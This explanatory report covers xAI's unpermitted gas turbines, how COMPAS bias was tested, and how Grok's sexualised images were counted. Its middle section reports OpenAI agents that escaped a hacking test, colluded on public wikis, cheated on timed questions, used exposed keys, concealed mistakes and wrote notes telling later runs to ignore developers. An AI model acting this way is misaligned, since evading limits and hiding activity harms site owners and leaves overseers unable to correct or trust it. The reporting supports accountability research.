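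SELC credits its own legal threat with the removal. On 17 June it gave xAI 60 days' notice of a lawsuit on behalf of the NAACP, and xAI then removed every turbine that its permit application did not cover. The chamber's announcement suggests that xAI had already planned to remove many of them, but the notice may explain why xAI didn't keep the rest as backup. The photographs came before both the announcement and the notice, but so did the work on the substation, and nothing public shows which of these led xAI to remove the turbines.

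### What an image can prove

An ordinary photograph proves that a turbine is on the site, which can matter legally because the Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction, not only before operation. A sharp photograph can also show whether the owner has fitted pollution controls. Selective catalytic reduction, which can remove more than 90% of the NOx from a turbine's exhaust, needs a large, boxy duct and a tall stack.

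A thermal image shows that a turbine was hot at one moment, but not how hard it was running. Counting the hot turbines usually gives a minimum for how many the owner uses, since a turbine that is cold at noon may run that evening. The count can also be too high, because a turbine stays warm for a while after it stops.

Neither aerial nor thermal photographs measure pollution. Measuring the turbines' pollution requires instruments in the exhaust stack, or monitors in the surrounding air and a way to separate the turbines' share from that of traffic and other industry. The closest thing to a measurement in Memphis was a study that TIME cited in August 2025. According to SELC's summary, the study used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived. The study measured gas in the air, so comparing levels before and after cannot establish how much of the increase came from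 xAI.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

Once the thermal images were public, the argument shifted from how many turbines were running to whether xAI could legally run them without permits. Willison quoted a webinar speaker defending xAI, who said that temporary sources could stay "for up to 364 days a year" without a permit. The county health department took much the same position. On 2 July 2025 it granted a permit for 15 turbines and, according to SELC, adopted a policy that let any company install and run temporary turbines without a permit. SELC appealed, arguing that the Clean Air Act contains no such exemption. In December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot without deciding the question.

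The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the opposing argument as it applies to the Mississippi site that xAI built next. Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources" but do not define them. Federal rules define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine on a trailer does not propel itself or carry anything, so it could only be a nonroad engine. But that category excludes engines covered by the federal emission standards for new stationary equipment, which apply to gas turbines above a certain size. Under those standards, a stationary turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability". On this reading, putting a turbine of that size on a trailer does not make it a mobile source, so the exemption does not apply.

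The same brief argues that calling the turbines temporary does not help xAI either, because Mississippi's rules provide a special permit for facilities that will stay at a site only temporarily. Photographs supported this part of the case too, showing concrete pads under the turbines. The plaintiffs' engineer also listed 17 transformers and permanent-looking gas, water and power lines. One of the smaller models weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is almost 100 feet long.

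The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported this reading of the law but did not enforce it. In a rule published on 15 January 2026, it wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, and warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". But when reporters asked about xAI, the EPA referred them to local permitting authorities. By April it had taken no action, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

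### The same method in Southaven

Mayo had told a meeting in Memphis that xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first site. In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the company's second data centre, Colossus 2. On 25 July Mayo told the state's Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt as long as each stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months. xAI brought in the first three turbines on 1 August.

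The state regulator therefore knew about these turbines before they arrived. It also received regular updates from xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, whose emails the NAACP later filed in court. Southaven's residents learned about them much later. SELC says the first public sign was neighbours' complaints about the noise in November.

Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that covers climate policy, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA published its rule. *'A different set of rules'*, published with the Guardian, reported that the footage, which several experts analysed, showed 15 unpermitted turbines running. Floodlight also obtained public records showing that xAI had used 18 since at least November. xAI did not respond to requests for comment. The Mississippi regulator told Floodlight that the turbines were portable units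 under state law and that the EPA's rule had not changed this.

Floodlight's footage added evidence independent of SELC, which was preparing to sue xAI and so had an interest in what its own pictures showed. But Floodlight wrote in its headline that xAI was "flouting clean air regulations", which the footage could not prove. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that running the turbines was "a violation of the law", but the state regulator disagreed and no court had yet decided the question.

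xAI kept adding turbines while the argument went on:

| Date | Turbines on site | Running | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | At least 9 | Aerial and thermal images from a SouthWings flight |
| 11 December 2025 | 18, with 9 more due within a week | 18 described as operational | Consultant's email to the state regulator |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 15 | Floodlight's thermal drone footage |
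| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Not shown | Satellite image |
| June 2026 | 57 | Not shown | Court filings |

The June figure comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In March the state had granted xAI a permit for 41 turbines at the same address, but the permit covered different models from the 27 then on the site, so it did not make those 27 legal.

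### How much the turbines pollute

Nearly all the pollution figures in news stories about Southaven are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measured emissions. The legal term is "potential to emit", roughly the amount a plant would release in a year if it ran as hard as its design and any binding limits allowed. Regulators use this figure to decide which permit a plant needs, because they have to decide before the plant runs.

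Engineers first identify each turbine's model, partly by the shape of its stacks. In the NAACP's thermal image, one common model at Southaven has round stacks and another has rectangular ones. They then look up the manufacturer's ratings for each model. Adding the rated capacities of the 27 turbines gives (14 × 13) + (4 × 22) + (9 × 25) = 495 MW. Based on the manufacturers' emission rates, the same turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of NOx a year. The six turbines that xAI added in the spring bring the total to 2,508 tons. Those six alone could emit 775 tons, more than three times the 250 tons at which the Clean Air Act treats a plant like this one as a major source.

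The plant that Mississippi did permit has 41 turbines, which can generate 1,200 MW, and is allowed to emit 423 tons of NOx a year, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The 27 unpermitted turbines could emit 3.5 tons per megawatt, ten times as much. Most of the difference comes from catalytic controls, which the larger unpermitted models lacked.

Another comparison in the case is less fair because it sets one plant's maximum potential emissions against another's reported emissions. The NAACP's brief calls xAI's plant by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area and notes that the next largest emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year. xAI's 27 turbines would have had to emit about 43% of their potential to exceed that. They may well have done so, but a thermal image of 15 hot turbines cannot confirm it, especially since the models with catalytic controls emit much less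 than the others.

Reporting can easily blur the difference between what the plant is able to emit and what it actually emits. In October 2026 the environmental law group Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP together with SELC, wrote in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the plant was "able to emit" more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year. Two weeks later the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* said that the facility "allegedly emits" that amount.

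### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary on 14 April 2026 over the 27 turbines, under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the Act. The complaint reproduced the aerial and thermal images from October. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued.

In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon called the data centre critical to national security. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its chatbot, Grok, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). None of this contradicted what the photographs showed.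 On 19 October the district court let the department join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own. Four days later the department filed a new complaint, asking the court to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection.

On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. xAI had argued that it relied on the state regulator's letter. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brown found the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but that the court was not bound by that position. The ruling rejects xAI's main defence but does not finally decide whether the company broke the law. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, which covers developments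 in the case up to 30 October, lists no decision on the injunction.

The thermal flight over Memphis disproved the mayor's claim within weeks. But at Southaven, xAI ran turbines for more than a year while the state approved them, the EPA declined to act and the courts considered whether the NAACP could sue. The delay was valuable to xAI. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so xAI could be fined up to about $57 million for a single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling. Colossus 2 had cost roughly $36 billion by June, on Epoch AI's figures. An injunction would hurt xAI far more than such a fine, because it would cut off power that the data centre needs.

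## Traces that AI agents left on public websites

An AI agent that edits a public website usually leaves a public record of the text, the time and often the network address. In late August 2026 a small group of independent researchers searched for such records. They found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents, most of them on a German wiki that people had almost stopped using. OpenAI had never publicly mentioned the wiki when the researchers published the posts on 4 September. Reuters reported the discovery the same day.

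The search followed the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the platform. Two accounts of the breach came out on 26 August. For one of them, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. That account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reported roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledged "rare cases" in which agents had found ways to collaborate during training. Neither account explicitly mentioned the wiki.

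The agents on the wiki seem to have been a separate group that OpenAI had given timed questions to research online. They used the site to share answers, cheat and help one another get around the limits on what they could do.

### Finding and rebuilding the posts

Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd was a quantitative trader before he turned to AI research. They worked with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. The group started by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent in this position might be able to write on. Its answer included early wikis, and in reply to a follow-up question, it named the software that appears to run the German site. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the part of the group's appendix that describes this step.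 This kind of search finds agents only on sites that someone thought to check, so it can't show how many other sites they used.

The wiki, called DseWiki, is a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers. People had edited it only about 20 times in the previous decade, so the agents' posts were easy to recognise.

A moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them, but the wiki keeps a history of edits, which the researchers used to rebuild the deleted pages. A few pages are permanently lost because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another affected site only those longer than 100. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki. The rest were on sites such as PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org.

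The group published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on a website it named collusion.wiki, with a copy of the posts. The original wiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, so readers who went there to check would have exposed their own. The researchers tried to remove all personal information from their copy and left out human edits, except moderators' deletions of agents' posts. Anyone could download the data, and within hours Willison had turned it into a searchable database. Readers could recount the posts and check the dates, but unless they went back to the wiki's own history, they had to rely on the researchers' judgment of which edits came from agents.

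The edit times let the researchers set the activity beside the dates that OpenAI had published for the Hugging Face breach:

| Date (2026) | On public wikis | In OpenAI's systems and at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May | First attempt to edit a public wiki | First entry on the internal message board |
| 24–26 May | First successful post on DseWiki | An agent gains internet access it should not have |
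| 16 June | Sudden jump in posting, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | |
| 21 June | First visit from network addresses linked to OpenAI | |
| 22 June | Posting stops | |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit | Start of the period METR could examine |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of posts | |
| 9–13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |

### Attributing the posts to OpenAI

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names. About half, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link with OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can sign a wiki post with such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. collusion.wiki also lists Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, among the routes the agents used, so for some posts the address could not show where they came from.

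The visits from OpenAI's network in San Francisco are better evidence, because an outsider can't easily fake a visit from a company's network and these visitors browsed the site as a person would. But the visits only show who read the pages. OpenAI's staff could in principle have come across pages written by another company's agents, or a hoax.

A hoax is hard to believe, because the hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts about obscure research questions over several weeks, on a site that nobody read, and then wait for someone to notice. Reuters also had evidence that did not depend on the logs. Two people familiar with the matter said in its story that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. The Jerusalem Post ran that story as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. When TechSpot covered the discovery, it still noted that nobody had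 independently confirmed the attribution. OpenAI settled the question on 5 September by referring to "our agents" in a public statement.

### What OpenAI knew in June

The researchers also inferred from the same logs that OpenAI had found the posts in late June and said nothing. The agents had posted on 26 of the 30 days before addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared, and they stopped posting a day later. The visits on 26 June made up 30% of all the activity the researchers attributed to people at the company.

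collusion.wiki concludes that OpenAI probably intervened. The agents' run might also have been due to end, but then it ended by chance on the day after the first visit, and chance doesn't explain why visitors from 33 OpenAI addresses looked at a dormant German wiki four days later. The posts of 1 and 2 July complicate the picture a little. OpenAI may have stopped one group of agents without preventing others from using the same site.

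Even if the inference is right, it shows only that some employees knew, and such knowledge can stay with a few people. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, one internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The people who spoke to Reuters said officials had learned of the wiki "weeks" before September, which could mean July or August. Both accounts can be true if engineers dealt with the posts in June and executives heard about them later.

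The researchers could not see the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which OpenAI keeps. Without it, they could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested, or how so many of them came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggested that training might have rewarded agents that used the wiki, so that later agents started out knowing to look there. OpenAI could check this in its records, but the posts alone cannot confirm it.

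METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. These suggested that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the wiki's busiest week. It also excluded the earlier incidents that happened during training, and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment, but used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

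Wijk and colleagues also wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, said in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Von Arx's group needed nothing from OpenAI and chose its own dates, but it could not find out why the agents did what they did.

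### OpenAI's explanation

Reuters and the researchers refused to let OpenAI read the findings before publication. A spokesperson said this left the company "unable to meaningfully respond". Gizmodo was not convinced, because Reuters' sources had said that OpenAI already knew about the incident. The spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach, so the company evidently knew which events the reporters meant. Still, showing OpenAI the timeline would have let it correct mistakes and made it harder for the company to avoid saying when it first learned of the posts.

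It has avoided saying so. The statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, gives three reasons for not disclosing the wiki:

- OpenAI had historically treated misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as a research question, to cover in publications such as system cards.
- It considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared", in publications about its coding agents and about GPT-5.6.
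- Neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that looks nothing like a security incident.

There was no disclosure standard, but OpenAI could have disclosed the case without one. The comparison with earlier cases is harder to accept, because this one affected people outside the company. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer in Austria who hosts the site, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had still not contacted him. Neither man could have learned whose agents he was dealing with from a system card paragraph about agents using the internet in unintended ways.

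Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, called OpenAI's handling of the incident a cover-up. His main evidence is OpenAI's 31 August reply to questions from members of Congress. He argues that one of the questions rather clearly asked about such cases. Casar (2026), the congressman who had sent the questions, called the reply "insufficient" on 2 September, two days before the public first heard of the wiki. Four people familiar with the matter said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

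The posts had been on dozens of public websites for more than two months before anyone reported them, and it took a deliberate search to find them. A company could therefore have had a reason to hide the incident, although Willison could not see why one would try when the evidence was already public. OpenAI said it had decided how to classify the incident and had not disclosed it separately. The public record doesn't show who wrote the August reply or what they knew, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI meant to mislead Congress.

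Von Arx alleged that the Hugging Face attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This is hard to support because her own group believes that different agents carried out the attack, and because OpenAI let its hacking tests resume in July even after it had found and repaired damage that agents had done to its own systems.

### The search for more sites

Other people began using the released data within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told the agent to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord, which soon said it had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautioned that most of these finds were only a handful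 of posts, that nobody had independently confirmed many of them, and that volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company.

By 9 September Reuters had reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Three had posted their findings on social media and three had shared them privately. Satter and Seetharaman describe the investigators' methods in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many looked for strings of data from the German wiki that also appeared elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for attempts to answer the same unusual questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. They traced some of the posts to Azure addresses.

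Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every site, but everyone it spoke to put the number above 10, and most named the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and university link shorteners.

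That agreement is weaker evidence than six separate discoveries would be, because many of the investigators were matching posts against the same data. If the original group had mistaken another program's posts for an agent's, the others could have repeated the mistake. Once the names and phrases were public, a prankster could also have copied them onto any open website, so a match was much stronger evidence if the site's own records dated it to May, June or July.

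The affected sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish tech workers, and a site for people who enjoy difficult games. Agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki. On some text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question.

DeGraff discovered that agents had used other people's exposed access keys to collect figures from an FBI site that publishes crime statistics. This finding was easy to exaggerate, and *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database". Satter and Seetharaman similarly described the messages on the newly found sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Anyone could edit the German wiki that many headlines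 said agents had "hijacked".

OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. It said a broader review had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale.

### Which cases outsiders found

More incidents came out during September. Outsiders found some of them, while others became public only because OpenAI or a government disclosed them:

| What the agents did | Who found it | Who made it public (2026) |
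|---|---|---|
| Posted on the German wiki | Von Arx's group, though OpenAI's staff had probably seen it first | The researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| Posted on more than 10 other sites | Several outside investigators | The investigators and Reuters, by 9 September |
| Concealed mistakes, looked for exposed access keys, uploaded files to public sites | OpenAI | OpenAI, 16 September |
| Broke into an Australian government health-data portal | OpenAI, in August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |
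| Leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI | OpenAI, 25 September |
| Used websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census data in unexpected ways | OpenAI, according to the company | OpenAI, 25 September |
| Tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, an AI research lab | Transluce, 25 September |

Outsiders mostly found text that agents had left in public. They had little chance of discovering the Australian break-in, because the evidence was in private logs. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, OpenAI uncovered the activity in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a general government inbox. He told Sam Altman that this was unacceptable. Another Reuters story, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* in The Jerusalem Post, also reports that OpenAI had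 by then notified "dozens" of third parties of improper activity.

It is not always clear who deserves credit for finding these traces. Transluce said it had come across data on the open web with new details of agents' activity on US government sites, and had told OpenAI about it. OpenAI announced the activity on the Securities and Exchange Commission's sites the same day Transluce published, and said its own review had found it. Both may have found some of the activity independently.

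Transluce reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites run by five states, but said some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). By then Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported similar behaviour by their own agents, so investigators could no longer assume that such activity came from OpenAI's agents.

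### What changed after the discovery

OpenAI's disclosure framework is the change most clearly connected to the wiki. The company promised the framework in the statement confirming the incident, a day after the researchers published, and released it on 16 September. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosure.

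The framework sets no fixed number of days for complex cases involving third parties. An incident like the one on the wiki, where agents wrote thousands of posts on other people's websites, could easily count as such a case. OpenAI may issue an early notice in these cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

However, the framework has produced information that no outsider could have found. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developers. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries, all inside its own systems. Readers can't tell how complete OpenAI's disclosures are. By late September, the company, outside researchers and Australia's prime minister had together disclosed more than 15 incidents, according to the Reuters story on the leaked images in The Jerusalem Post. But a person briefed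 on OpenAI's review had told Reuters that it had found roughly two dozen by mid-September and that the number was still rising.

Two senators wrote to Altman that month, for different reasons. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, cited collusion.wiki and an online discussion of further sites in his letter of 9 September, which can therefore be traced directly to the discovery. He asked for a list of every website the agents had used to coordinate, and asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages. He also asked when OpenAI had learned of the other sites, noting that the researchers' work suggested it knew about the German one by June. However, he treated the wiki and the Hugging Face attack as parts of one "rogue operation", while the researchers believed that two separate groups of agents were responsible.

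Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a Senate subcommittee inquiry a day later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was responding to OpenAI's own findings on the Hugging Face breach and complained about the redactions in them. He asked 16 questions about the breach and OpenAI's response. He also wrote that Americans deserved to know about "other incidents of AI models going rogue", so the wiki may have added to his concern. The inquiry would probably have gone ahead without it.

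The discovery did not cause OpenAI's summer pause in training. On 26 August, more than a week before the researchers published, OpenAI said it was delaying some of its most advanced training because of the Hugging Face breach. TechSpot reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models that OpenAI planned to release, with its largest planned training run still on hold. Managers who privately knew about the wiki could have taken it into account, but OpenAI cited only the breach and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as reasons for its new safeguards. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, but by then so many other incidents had become public that nobody can say how much the wiki contributed.

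### Whether OpenAI had to report the wiki

American law probably did not require a report. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events", and those laws define incidents narrowly, which supports his claim.

The European Commission would not say when OpenAI sent its report on the wiki. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of up to 15 days for a first report. If the 15-day deadline applied, and if OpenAI understood on 21 June what its agents were doing, the report was due by 6 July, two months before the public heard of the wiki. But, as Constantin pointed out, it is doubtful that any of the code's deadlines covered the wiki.

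On 9 September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for a stricter rule that would require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Such a rule would probably have covered the wiki, because OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web without writing on it. A company could argue, however, that this limit was part of the test and not a security control.

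## Testing AI products from outside

Outsiders could find the wiki posts because OpenAI's agents had written them in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, so investigators usually have to use a chatbot themselves to learn how it behaves. Such tests use the input-and-output method that Diakopoulos described in 2014, and usually compare the outputs with some standard. Investigators can also collect outputs that the product has already given other people, as reporters did in a well-known early study of this kind.

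### The COMPAS risk score

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges were its main users. The developer, Northpointe, did not publish how it calculated the scores. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

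Of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. The program made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as a risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

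Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, since flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy a judge, but that defendants had reason to see it differently, especially those the program had flagged by mistake.

Both sides can be right, because they divide by different totals. Northpointe started with everyone the program had flagged and asked how many reoffended. ProPublica started with everyone who did not reoffend and asked how many the program had flagged. Suppose a score works equally well, in Northpointe's sense, for two groups with different reoffending rates:

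| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The general rule follows from the same steps. If *p* is the group's reoffending rate, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then:

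share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *t* and *v* both at 60%, the wrongly flagged share is 0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which grows with the reoffending rate. If the groups' reoffending rates differ and some flags are wrong, no score can make all three measures equal across the groups. A designer could raise the wrongly flagged share in Group B to 40% while still catching 60% of its reoffenders, but then only 180 of the 460 people flagged, or 39%, would reoffend.

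In Broward County the recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants, so even a score that met Northpointe's standard would have produced a gap like the one ProPublica found. The gap is real and matters to the people it disadvantages, but it is not evidence that Northpointe used race in the calculation. The recorded rates are also open to question because they are based on arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will seem to reoffend more.

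ProPublica's data also contained an error, which came to light three years later. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their main dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the share of flagged people who reoffended, the measure Northpointe preferred. It made little difference to the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, so ProPublica's main finding survived. Other people could check the analysis because ProPublica had released its data.

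### Designing a test

A chatbot is harder to test than COMPAS because it can give different answers to the same question and its developer can change it at any time. The tester has to make four decisions, and each affects what the result means.

Testers first choose their inputs. They can copy questions people commonly ask to see how the product performs in ordinary use, or write difficult ones to find where it fails. Both approaches are legitimate, but a failure rate from difficult questions is weak evidence of the average user's experience.

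The tester then has to decide how many answers to collect. One bad answer proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. For *n* independent answers with a failure rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 14% of answers fail, the margin is about 7 percentage points with 100 answers and 2 points with 1,000. Asking one question 1,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that question only.

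Testers need scoring criteria that someone else could apply, preferably written before the testers see the answers. Large tests often use a second AI model to score the answers, in which case a person should check a sample of its decisions.

Finally, the tester must choose which version to test. Developers sell access to their models through an interface for programmers, which makes it easy to send thousands of prompts automatically. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and web search. Even two people using the same website can get different results. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reported on a university project studying these differences, though the project's researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

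### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X. Anyone who tags it in a reply can ask it to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in other people's photographs. Researchers could therefore sample the images Grok had already posted instead of requesting any themselves.

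AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January 2026. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content, and used Google's Gemini model to classify them. Gemini identified people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions, although a sample that small can only confirm a figure like 53% to within about ten percentage points.

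Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, in any clothing. Bouchaud reviewed this subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal or transparent clothes, about 0.15% of the sample. Some of the children in the wider subset looked younger than five. In most of the other cases, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and Grok had then sexualised them when other users told it to.

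The requests were also public, so the study has some evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's original post. But these figures cover all mentions of Grok, and about a quarter or more of those were image requests.

AI Forensics was less precise about some of these details when it summarised the study for policymakers. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok as 50,000 posts "prompting Grok for image generation". It also reports that 83% of requesters appeared male. In the original study, software detected a face in only 30% of the requesters' profile pictures and classified 83% of those faces as male. First names, where users gave them, also suggested that most requesters were male.

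The most widely quoted estimate, that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images, came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and used an AI tool to help find the sexualised ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes its definition, which covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", and images showing sexual fluids.

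Using the tool, CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of its sample, including 101 that probably showed children. It then scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted in those 11 days, and estimated a total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures.

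The calculation is sound for a random sample, but the total of three million is more reliable than the estimate for children. Sampling error could shift the three million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. It is also more sensitive to classification mistakes. If CCDH misjudged 50 of the 20,000 images, the overall total would barely change, but the estimate for children could be wrong by half.

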